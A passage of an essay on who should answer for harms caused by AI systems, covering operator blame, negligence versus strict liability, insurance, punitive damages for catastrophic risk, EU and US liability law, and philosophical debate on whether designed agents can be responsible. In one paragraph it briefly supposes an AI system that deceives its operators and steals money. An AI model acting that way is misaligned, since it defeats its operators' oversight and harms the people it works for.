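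The contrast between the two cases is imperfect, because prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury can divide fault between parties who committed no crime. Uber also faced some consequences, since it reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. But only Vasquez faced the public condemnation of a criminal case, and Uber had far more power than she did over how its cars would behave in the future.

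### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator of an automated system, someone in Vasquez's position, can take the blame for a failure over which she had only limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

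One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots let the plane stall. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that pilots had less practice at flying by hand because of automation, and then had to take over from it at the most difficult moment.

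Operators can still be blameworthy. Vasquez could probably have prevented Herzberg's death by watching the road, which was her job and would have taken little effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would therefore give her a high degree of blameworthiness. Blaming one safety driver may also make others more attentive, and some would probably pay less attention if they could pass all the blame to the manufacturer.

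Consequentialists object to blaming only the nurses. People are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and the threat of punishment can improve their attention only so much. A company can predict this when it designs the job. Suppose the triage system makes 100 dangerous errors a year across all hospitals (again, the figures are invented), and nurses catch 60 of them, leaving 40 patients at risk. If harsher blame leads nurses to catch 65, 35 patients remain at risk. If the developer instead halves the number of errors and nurses catch the same proportion, 20 patients remain at risk. Blaming only the nurses does a little good, but it may also persuade managers and the public that they have dealt with the problem, which makes the larger improvement less likely.

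Porter and colleagues' conditions for a fair duty support the same conclusion. If a hospital wants a nurse to be the final safeguard, it has to give her enough time to examine patients the system rates as low-risk and the authority to overrule those ratings. A nurse who must approve two hundred ratings in a shift lacks that time and has little real control, and the person who set her workload could do more than she can to prevent the next death.

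## Who should pay when nobody was careless?

Even when the triage firm is right to release its system without further testing, some patients die because of the system's errors. Their families lose income, pay for funerals and may have children to raise. If nobody compensates them, they bear the losses from a decision that mostly benefited other people.

A consequentialist can support making the firm pay without blaming it. Compensation moves money to people who need it and gives firms a reason to prevent harms they expect to pay for. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. He suggested placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can reduce accident costs at the lowest price.

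Calabresi also cared about how much a loss hurts the person who bears it. A €100,000 loss can ruin a family, but it does little harm when a thousand hospitals share it by each paying €100 more for their software. He counted the expense of running the courts too, because a rule that prevents a few accidents may not be worth years of litigation.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, someone who causes harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability they pay even if they were careful. American courts have long applied strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, that are dangerous even when done carefully.

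The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. If the precaution would only lower the risk, P should be the reduction in probability.

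Suppose a fault in the triage system has a 2% chance each year of doing €50 million of harm (the figures are invented). The developer can cut the chance to 1% by spending €0.3 million a year on testing. The deployer, a hospital group, can also cut it to 1% by spending €0.4 million a year on checking the ratings. Once either of them has acted, the other's precaution adds nothing. Either precaution prevents 0.01 × €50 million = €0.5 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, so it is worth taking one of them.

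If neither acts, both are negligent under the Hand test, because precautions costing €0.3 million and €0.4 million would each have prevented €0.5 million of expected harm. But if both act, they spend €0.7 million to prevent that same €0.5 million. The best outcome is for only the developer to act, so the developer should be liable. Without testing, it expects to pay 0.02 × €50 million = €1 million a year in damages. With testing, it spends €0.3 million and expects to pay €0.5 million in damages, a total of €0.8 million, so it tests.

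Making the hospital group liable would also get the system tested, but the group would spend €0.4 million on testing that the developer could do for €0.3 million. The group might instead offer the developer €0.35 million to do the testing, which would leave both better off. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that whom the law makes liable matters less when people can bargain easily. Patients cannot strike such a deal with a developer they have never heard of, so leaving the loss with them will not get the system tested.

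Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. To apply the Hand test, a judge has to find out what the testing would have cost and how much it would have helped. Under strict liability, the developer does this calculation itself, with better information, and pays for its own mistakes. The judge still has to decide what caused the harm, which can be difficult.

### The risk that testing leaves

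After testing, a 1% chance of disaster remains, which amounts to an expected €0.5 million of harm each year. The developer pays for this harm under strict liability, but under a negligence rule the patients bear it because the developer was careful.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice of liability rule affects how much of a risky activity takes place. A negligence rule gives people a reason to drive carefully but little reason to drive less, because courts look at how someone drove and rarely at whether the trip was worth making. The same applies to selling software. Suppose the triage system earns the developer €0.7 million a year before it pays for testing or compensation. Under a negligence rule, the developer keeps €0.4 million after testing and goes on selling, although the remaining risk costs patients €0.5 million. Under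 strict liability, it would have to pay that €0.5 million and would lose €0.1 million a year, so it withdraws the system.

Withdrawal is the right result only if nobody else benefits much from the system. Suppose patients gain another €0.4 million a year from diagnoses that tired staff would have missed, and the developer cannot charge for this. The system then does €0.3 million more good than harm, but strict liability still drives it off the market. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls the effect on innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, but counters that the rule only makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. That is true, but a developer that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit will sometimes withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

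A government could fix this by paying developers for the benefits they cannot charge for. A negligence rule also helps such developers, but it does so by leaving the people their products injure to bear the losses.

### A developer with €20 million

So far the developer has been able to pay in full. If its assets are only €20 million, it cannot lose more than that, whether the harm is €50 million or €500 million. Testing then lowers its expected payment by 0.01 × €20 million = €0.2 million. Since testing costs €0.3 million, a developer that cares only about money will not test. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

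The negligence rule does better here than strict liability. The table gives the developer's expected costs for a year, in millions of euros, assuming that courts can always tell whether the developer tested.

| Rule | Developer's assets | Without testing | With testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 50 or more | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | Yes |
| Strict liability | 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | No |
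| Negligence | 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |

Under a negligence rule, a developer that tests owes no damages, so testing saves it the full €0.4 million. This advantage disappears if courts detect carelessness only half the time, because testing then saves only €0.2 million.

Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. In this example, testing starts to pay for itself under strict liability when a developer has €30 million, because 1% of €30 million is €0.3 million. But a developer with €30 million would still pay for too little of the remaining risk, so it might sell a system that does more harm than good. Only a €50 million minimum would remove both problems, and that would keep out small firms with safe products.

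Compulsory insurance is easier on small firms. An insurer covering the full €50 million would need to charge at least €1 million a year for an untested system and €0.5 million for a tested one. The developer then saves €0.5 million in premiums by spending €0.3 million on testing, as long as the insurer can check that the testing took place. If the insurer cannot check, it will charge both kinds of developer the same, and an insured developer will have no financial reason to test. Insurers may also struggle to set premiums for a new technology with little claims history, especially when one fault can affect every customer at once.

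The remaining possibility is to make the hospital group pay, if it has the money. Its precaution costs €0.1 million more than the developer's, but that is better than nobody taking any precaution. The hospital group could also refuse to buy from developers without insurance, and it can find out who is insured much more easily than patients can.

### When no award would be large enough

Some harms would exceed the assets of any company and its insurers. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt its developer, and beyond that point the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might be. In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes,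 such as human extinction, for which compensation would not be feasible.

Suppose a developer with €10 billion has a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost €1 trillion. The expected harm is €100 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than its €10 billion, so its own expected loss is only €1 million a year. A precaution costing €5 million that halved the risk would prevent €50 million of expected harm but save the developer only €0.5 million.

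In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes charging for a catastrophe before it happens. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation when the harm is small enough to pay for but correlated with an uninsurable risk. An example might be a system that deceives its operators and steals some money, if the same tendency could lead a more capable system to do something far worse. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers and deployers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

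As a simplified example, suppose the system also has a 10% chance each year of a smaller incident of this kind, costing €5 million. To make the developer expect to pay the missing €100 million, the court needs to add €100 million / 0.1 = €1 billion to the compensation. If the €5 million precaution halves the chance of both the incident and the catastrophe, it cuts the developer's expected payments by about €50 million, so the developer will take it.

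The award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the true figure is 1 in a million, the right addition is €10 million, and €1 billion is a hundred times too much. Experts could disagree by that much, and each side in a lawsuit would hire its own experts. A developer might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. The court would then have to notice this and increase the damages for the incidents that still occurred.

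Developers who had done nothing wrong would also have to pay punitive damages of this kind. The Washington Legal Foundation objected in the Tesla appeal that such damages are for wrongdoing, and that objection would be stronger in the case of these developers. A consequentialist will care less about the payment's name than its effect, but it might be wise to call it something else so that nobody takes it as evidence of guilt.

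The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. Without insurance, a developer with €20 million could not pay €1 billion in damages.

In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works badly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a smaller incident first. He also accepts that it cannot cover the harm a laboratory does by catching up with its rivals and leading them to move faster with less caution. He still thinks liability should be the main way of governing advanced AI, and in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) he defends this view against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way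 to fill gaps until governments regulate. His own exceptions seem to favour regulation for the worst risks. If a catastrophe might come without warning, the only chance to influence the developer's decision is before release, and an inspector can do that before anyone is hurt.

### Responsibility without fault

Some philosophers want to extend the idea behind strict liability from payment to moral responsibility. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi considers harms that result from many acts, none of which is wrong on its own. An engineer might choose reasonable training data for the triage system and a hospital might choose a reasonable threshold for urgent cases, and the combination might kill someone. Floridi proposes assigning full responsibility, by default, to everyone in the network whose acts helped cause the harm, whatever they intended. Someone can be released if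 there is good reason. People should know this beforehand, so that they have a reason to find out how their work combines with everyone else's.

Floridi's proposal to hold everyone involved fully responsible could do a lot of good if it led the engineer and the hospital to talk to each other. It also stops anyone from using a small share of the responsibility as an excuse. But if the developer and the hospital group each treat the whole €50 million harm as theirs to prevent, they may waste money by both paying for the same precaution. And it does little good to hold a nurse fully responsible when the nurse can change neither the data nor the threshold. The proposal therefore works best as a starting point, after which investigators release anyone who could not have helped prevent the harm.

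Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, and would then be liable to blame and punishment. They treat this as a condition of her post and compare her to a patient who accepts some of the risks of an operation by consenting to it. Kiener replies that blame requires fault. If the officer took every precaution, having accepted responsibility beforehand cannot make her blameworthy, and if she was careless, she is blameworthy whether or not she accepted it.

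Kiener also considers punishing her under strict criminal liability, which does not require proof of fault. He objects that a conviction for killing civilians would carry a serious stigma, and that she could not foresee what she was agreeing to answer for. Letting her decide case by case whether to accept responsibility would be fairer to her, but might leave nobody to answer for some killings.

Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead. Before or after an AI system causes harm, someone who helped develop or use it could commit to explaining the harm to the victims, apologising and trying to prevent a repeat. He compares this to a promise, since the victims gain a claim that they can insist on or waive. A stranger could not do this, because an apology from someone unconnected to the harm would mean nothing to the victims and might insult them. Kiener admits that nobody may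 volunteer, though an employer could make answerability a condition of certain jobs.

A firm that promises to pay for any harm owes the money even if it did nothing wrong, although a promise can't make anyone guilty. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Such a promise can also help buyers identify safer products, because it costs a developer less if its product is safer. In the €50 million example, a guarantee costs a developer €0.5 million a year in expected payments if it tests its system and €1 million if it doesn't. The guarantee is worth much less if the developer has only €20 million, because that is the most it can lose.

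### Is it unfair to the firm?

An obvious objection is that this takes money from people who did everything morality required of them. If the triage firm must pay as much as a careless firm would, it may reasonably ask why it should have bothered to be careful.

Part of the answer is that compensation is not a punishment. The firm's managers keep their liberty and, if the law is clear, their reputations. A careless firm can face blame and penalties on top of compensation, and Königs argued that deterrence matters most in such cases. A careful firm also pays less often because its products cause less harm.

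The families were not careless either. Their loss has already happened, and refusing to move it to the firm leaves it with people who had even less say in the decision. A critic can reply that suffering a misfortune is different from having the state take your money, so the state needs a positive reason to act. It has several here, because the firm created the risk, profits from it, and can insure against the payments or include them in its price. These reasons do not depend on consequentialism, and people with very different moral views accept them.

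Calabresi's principle is harder to defend when the cheapest cost avoider is a victim. Suppose patients could prevent the harm for €0.2 million a year by asking for second opinions. If only the cost of prevention mattered, they should bear the loss. A consequentialist can reply that most patients would never learn of the risk, and that bearing the loss would harm a family far more than a company. These replies are good, but they depend on the facts and would not protect a wealthy, well-informed patient. Calabresi avoided the problem by treating justice as a constraint on what accident law may do to reduce costs, but someone who is a consequentialist about everything can accept that constraint only if its results justify it.

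Another way to be fair to both sides is to compensate victims from a fund. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries since 1974, and people with covered injuries generally cannot sue for compensation. Families get money without finding a culprit, and no careful firm faces a ruinous bill. But a firm that pays the same levy whatever it does has no financial incentive to test. Charging dangerous firms more would restore some of that incentive. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly separates deterrence, market-driven governance and relief for victims, and treats the real problem as how to combine them.

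### The European directive

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability with several limits. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026 because the original text said "after 9 December", which would have left out products released that day.

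Member states also have to write the rules into national law by 9 December. As of late summer, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more had draft legislation, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Under the directive, the triage firm would count as the manufacturer. A hospital that only uses the system would not, although the family could still sue it for negligence under national law. This places no-fault liability on the developer, which is the right party in the €50 million example. If a nurse's mistake also contributed to the death, the firm would still owe the family the full amount. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim everything from any one of them, and that company can then seek to recover money from the others. Giving each party a Shapley share would instead require the family to collect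 from each one.

The family would still have to show that the system was defective, meaning that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If the system makes six errors where unaided staff would make ten, a court might decide that it is as safe as anyone could expect, and the family would then get nothing under the directive. So the directive doesn't make the firm pay for all of the risk that remains after it takes care, whereas pure strict liability would.

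A family that cannot examine the software will also struggle to prove that it was defective. If they have a plausible claim, a court can order the firm to disclose evidence, and if the firm refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise. This makes it riskier for a firm to respond to criticism by hiding test results. Courts can make a similar presumption when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Sweden thinks these presumptions effectively reverse the burden of proof, and that insurers are already taking this prospect into account in their premiums and conditions.

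Under the European Union's directive, Matthias's manufacturers could not use their elevators' unpredictability as a general excuse. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software the manufacturer can still update, this includes knowledge that emerged after release.

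This exception, the development-risk defence, is the closest the directive comes to excusing a firm for being careful, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what this firm knew. Countries can depart from it within limits. Finland plans to continue excluding it, while Germany and Sweden plan to keep it, partly to make insurance prices predictable and to encourage innovation. Their argument has some force, because a firm cannot test for a fault that no known method would reveal. But a firm that pays for such faults anyway has a reason to invent better methods and to sell fewer products that nobody understands.

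### The American drafts

US federal lawmakers have proposed several liability rules for AI but have not yet enacted one. The negligence standard in the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would make developers liable if their failure to exercise reasonable care caused harm (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

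A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes further. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harms, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. These are the harms developers are least able to pay for, so the rule would do much more good alongside compulsory insurance.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would combine liability with regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports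 that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

That description fits strict liability, since a model can do something its developer never intended despite every precaution. But Hashim and colleagues do not say whether a developer could defend itself by proving that it took care. In the €50 million example, the answer determines who bears the €0.5 million a year of expected harm that remains after testing. For catastrophes that no developer could pay for, the draft's provision for government evaluators inside AI companies is probably more useful. These evaluators would test models before the companies use or release them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

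## Does it matter that an AI system did not design itself?

The European directive and the American drafts all assign liability for an AI system's actions to people or companies. Many people would defend this on grounds that have little to do with compensation or deterrence. They would argue that engineers gave the triage system its aims and dispositions, that what it does in a particular case follows from these and from the circumstances, and that the engineers are therefore responsible for its actions.

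This argument doesn't explain why the origin of the system's aims should settle who answers for its actions. On a historical reading, an agent whose character other people engineered cannot be responsible for what it does, however capable it is. On a consequentialist reading, holding designers responsible is useful because they can alter the system, and their having built it matters only as evidence of who can do so. Both readings point to the firm in the triage case, but they lead to different conclusions if a system learns to understand moral reasons or if its designers lose the ability to change it.

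### Ann, Beth and the reward function

Most philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible point to something that robots lack, such as consciousness or emotions. Engineers can reply that they will build robots that have it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by imagining a robot that has all such features, including consciousness, emotions, and the ability to adopt the values it finds best supported by reasons. They still think the robot might not be responsible, because of how it came to have these features.

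They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that autonomy, in the sense of governing oneself by one's own values, depends on an agent's history. Engineers use the word more loosely, for any machine that can learn and act without an operator, so a self-driving car can be autonomous in their sense without choosing any of its goals.

In Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented, but she has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

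Unlike Beth, a newly built robot has no earlier values for anyone to destroy. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent who already has certain values and cannot get rid of them. Mele counts these values as compelled, even though the devil did not override any earlier ones. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. A robot may learn things its makers never expected, but it needs some objective to begin with. Without one, it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. The objective might be a reward function, the score that a learning system tries to maximise. The designers choose the objective, the robot cannot get rid of it, and it guides everything the robot learns afterwards.

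In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), the same two philosophers conclude more firmly that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are "products of engineering". They add that a robot that cannot be a moral agent cannot be partly responsible either, even as a member of a team that includes people.

### Is design a kind of manipulation?

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares designing a machine to what the philosopher Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control. People under such control do what they want, but someone else has secretly arranged for them to want it. We usually excuse them. Courtenage thinks a machine is permanently in this position, because its design determines both which options it considers and how it chooses among them.

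Companies also have designers, but Courtenage thinks they can still be responsible because they consist of people, whose wills the founders did not design. Directors who come to care about pollution can rewrite their company's policies. A machine that rewrites its own code is still bound by its original design, because it judges each change by standards that come from that design. Courtenage allows one possible exception, for a design so general that it hardly determines what the machine does. Engineers might tell a robot only to make people happy and leave it to learn how. Courtenage does not say how general the design would have to be.

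Even if design is like manipulation, it doesn't follow that the designers are to blame for what the machine does. The dean wronged Beth, and he intended her to behave as she now does. An engineer wrongs nobody by giving a triage system an aim, and she may have taken every reasonable precaution against its errors. So the historical reading shows at most that the system is not responsible. It doesn't show that the designers are, as the argument was supposed to, and if nobody else is responsible either, there is a responsibility gap.

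If the system were responsible, that would not excuse its designers. Both of Parfit's shooters can be fully to blame for a single killing, and in the same way a firm could be to blame for releasing an agent and the agent for what it then did.

### People do not choose their upbringing either

Nobody chooses their genes or their parents, and children get their first values from other people. If receiving a character from outside rules out responsibility, then humans don't seem to be responsible for what they do either.

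Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of outside influence matters. They describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to have doubts, gives up almost everything he believed, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could similarly abandon the aims its engineers gave it.

This difference is not so clear. The son must have used some of his values to reject the others, and he may have been unable to give up the ones he used. People cannot decide to stop feeling hungry, and few parents could decide to stop loving their children. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that a compelled value need not come from another agent. If so, evolution can compel values as thoroughly as an engineer can, and our deepest desires count against our autonomy. Courtenage's point about machines that rewrite their code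 has a similar problem, because a woman who reconsiders her upbringing does so with a mind her upbringing helped to form.

Some philosophers conclude that being designed makes no difference to whether an agent is responsible. Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), reviews their arguments. Much of the debate concerns Mele's story of Diana, who can predict the future perfectly and uses this ability to assemble a human zygote that will grow into Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man, thinks carefully and decides to do exactly what she wanted. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that someone like Ernie can be responsible, because responsibility depends on what he is like, not how he came to be that way. John Martin Fischer thinks history matters, but he agrees about Ernie, because Diana overrode no values that Ernie already had.

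Mele says that people who think responsibility is compatible with determinism should see no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of an ordinary man in a deterministic world. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who think the two are compatible and borrow their theory of autonomy from Mele.

Gudmunsen tries to distinguish designed agents such as Ernie from ordinary children, using Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of the "causal source" of an action, which is the earlier factor with the strongest and most dependable connection to it. A woman's decision to go home is normally the causal source of her going, because she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. Gudmunsen suggests that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it. Ordinary children can grow up to be autonomous on this test, because chance and evolution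 settle their genes and their parents do not dependably fix what they will do as adults. Ernie is not autonomous, and neither are present AI systems, since engineers who wanted different behaviour would have built something different.

The test separates people from present machines, but it has some strange results. Suppose Beth acquires Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field. No agent caused the change, so she meets the historical condition for autonomy, as Gudmunsen accepts. An AI system could also meet it if something like natural selection, rather than its makers, shaped its aims.

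Two triage systems could have identical code even if engineers designed one and the other evolved blindly inside a computer. They would send the same patients home and respond to correction in the same way, so it is hard to see why a hospital should hold one responsible and not the other. A firm that left the aims of its medical software to chance would probably be more careless than one that designed them, so it should not use the system's independence as an excuse.

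### Who can change the system?

A consequentialist does not have to decide whether Beth is autonomous. If her new habits do harm, criticism may change them, just as it might change Ann's, and stopping the dean would protect the rest of the department. In the triage case, a consequentialist likewise asks who could have prevented the error and who can prevent the next one.

For a consequentialist, responsibility often falls on the designers. They choose the system's objective and training data, can test it before release, and may be able to correct every copy at once. Parents have no such power over a grown child, and other people can reason with the child directly. A consequentialist can use this difference to answer the objection about upbringing, including Sparrow's comparison of programmers with parents. Children and machines both get their characters from elsewhere, but designers usually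 have far more control over the result than parents do, although this difference is one of degree and can shrink.

Suppose the developer hands the triage system over to a hospital group, along with the right to retrain it, and keeps no access. A year later, a nurse discovers that the system underrates chest pain in women. The developer can share what it knows, but only the hospital group can retrain the system, so the group should now be responsible for correcting it. The developer is still to blame for the original fault if ordinary testing would have revealed it before the handover, because it was careless when it still had control.

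If responsibility depended only on who has power now, firms could escape it by giving power away, so we should judge that decision too. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a serious fault will appear after the handover and kill one patient a month until someone repairs it. The developer could repair it in one month if it kept the ability to update the system, but the hospital group would need twelve. Giving up that ability would cause 0.2 × (12 − 1) = 2.2 additional expected deaths. Unless the handover does enough good to outweigh these deaths, the developer should keep the ability to send updates, and regulators might reasonably require it to.

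On the historical reading, none of this affects whether the system is responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä would exempt an engineered robot from responsibility even if nobody could alter it anymore. A consequentialist would assign someone to contain or replace it, and would also want to know whether criticism could influence the robot itself.

### Blaming a system that learns

Smart thought the lazy schoolboy was responsible because a schoolmaster could influence him. Some AI systems seem to pass the same test. If nurses mark a system's low rating as dangerous and the system learns from their marks, their disapproval changes what it does. Smart held the boy responsible even though his environment had made him lazy, so he would have no obvious reason to excuse the system just because engineers had made it careless.

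But the triage system would learn just as much if the nurses recorded the correct rating without disapproving. Blame does more than correction only if the recipient minds being blamed or comes to understand why the act was wrong. Jefferson's theory requires the capacity for this kind of understanding. A system that stops underrating chest pain after a thousand corrections has complied with what the nurses wanted. If it then noticed, without any correction, that it was neglecting patients who describe their symptoms badly, and gave their safety as its reason for changing, we would have some evidence of moral agency, though weak evidence, because a system can learn to give reasons that people like to hear.

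Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks we should not demand more of robots than we demand of people. Gogoshin believes that blame mostly trains people to follow rules. If so, a robot that can reliably follow its society's moral rules meets the standard people actually apply to one another. A stricter standard would probably exclude many people.

Gogoshin is right that we judge other people largely by their behaviour, but reliably following rules is different from responding to blame. A robot with fixed rules might behave perfectly for years and then make an error that criticism could not correct. This robot seems to qualify as a responsible agent under Gogoshin's standard but would not under Smart's test, and a consequentialist would want engineers to deal with it.

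The philosopher Christian List sets stricter conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). As Gogoshin summarises them, a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgments about its options and act on them, to get the information those judgments require, and to control which option it takes. A company can make such judgments through an ethics committee or a compliance department. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not also meet the conditions, though he does not claim that existing systems do. None of these conditions concerns who designed the agent, so Hakli and Mäkelä would say that List has left out a condition.

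Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some present or near-future systems are blameworthy in a more limited sense. A woman who steps on your foot to hurt you shows that she is cruel, but if she does it because someone pushed her, it reveals nothing about her character. In another of their examples, a taxi driver who cares only about profit runs over a man lying in a dark street because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. They argue that an AI system's conduct can likewise express a lack of good will, and that it can then be fitting for people to disapprove of the system. It does not follow that the system deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

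This sort of judgment can be useful. If a self-driving taxi has Travis's priorities, passengers and regulators should know that the problem is its aims rather than its brakes. They would still have to decide what to do, and its makers are responsible for changing its aims.

### What blaming a machine could achieve

Even if AI systems are never blameworthy, blaming them might do some good. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The point of blaming AI systems*, consider what blame does for people and how much of that would still work on a machine.

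They leave out retribution, which they do not think valuable and which probably cannot affect a system that feels nothing. They are more hopeful about changing behaviour. A human supervisor might review complaints and reprogram the system, or the system might learn from the complaints directly. It would not get defensive, as people often do, and weakness of will would not stop it from acting on what it had learned. But when a supervisor reprograms the system, she is the one who responds to the blame.

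Blame also affects people other than its target. We still condemn slaveholders and Nazis who died long ago, and doing so helps us work out our own values. Similarly, even if a self-driving car can't understand blame, someone who condemns it for putting its passengers' speed above pedestrians' safety can stand up for pedestrians and show others which norms she accepts. She may also start a conversation about how such cars should behave.

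Altehenger and Menges add that blame helps people manage their relationships. They imagine an AI system replacing Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. The system starts to neglect the staff plan because it is searching the internet for bargains, so the household stops relying on it. In their view, withdrawing trust in this way is a form of blame.

They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They also think one of the main objections to blaming those who are not blameworthy does not apply to AI systems. Such blame is usually unfair because it hurts someone who does not deserve it, but it probably does not hurt a machine.

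A consequentialist should compare these benefits with what people could achieve by blaming someone else. A pedestrian can protest just as loudly against the manufacturer, which can change the car. The household can stop trusting its software without blaming it, as people do with inaccurate scales.

Blaming the machine makes most sense when nobody else is available to blame. Altehenger and Menges give the example of a robot waiter that serves white customers before everyone else. A diner who objects on the spot shows solidarity with the other customers, which a later letter to the manufacturer would not do. She should probably still write the letter, since many other restaurants may have bought the same robot.

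### Suing the ship

Courts might also hold AI systems legally liable. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve practical problems. They argue that societies can confer some of these without the others. For instance, a court could impose sanctions on an AI system without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

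When a ship causes harm and its owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies, maritime law allows a court to seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it causes harm, there may be no one to sue, but a court could similarly seize its money or stop its software from running.

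This proposal is close to the consequentialist reading of the argument from design. Leibo and colleagues ask which responsibilities are useful to assign, and they do not think a system's nature or origin settles that question. But how useful it is to make a system liable depends on whether it has an owner. Seizing a ship influences an owner who wants it back, whereas an ownerless AI system may not respond to the threat of seizure. Seizing its money would still compensate its victims, and shutting it down would prevent further harm.

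The proposal could do damage if lawmakers applied it to systems that do have owners. Suppose an ownerless AI system holds €200,000 and causes €150,000 of harm. Making it liable pays the victims in full. Now suppose a company with €20 million runs an identical system, which causes €5 million of harm. If only the system is liable, the victims receive €200,000 and the company keeps its €20 million. Other companies would soon learn to keep very little money in their systems' accounts, and the law would have created another case of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

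Lawmakers could avoid most of this by making the company liable as well. List suggests that assets, financial guarantees or insurance might have to back an AI system's responsibility. Such backing would also help if it were large enough.

### Do people shift blame to machines?

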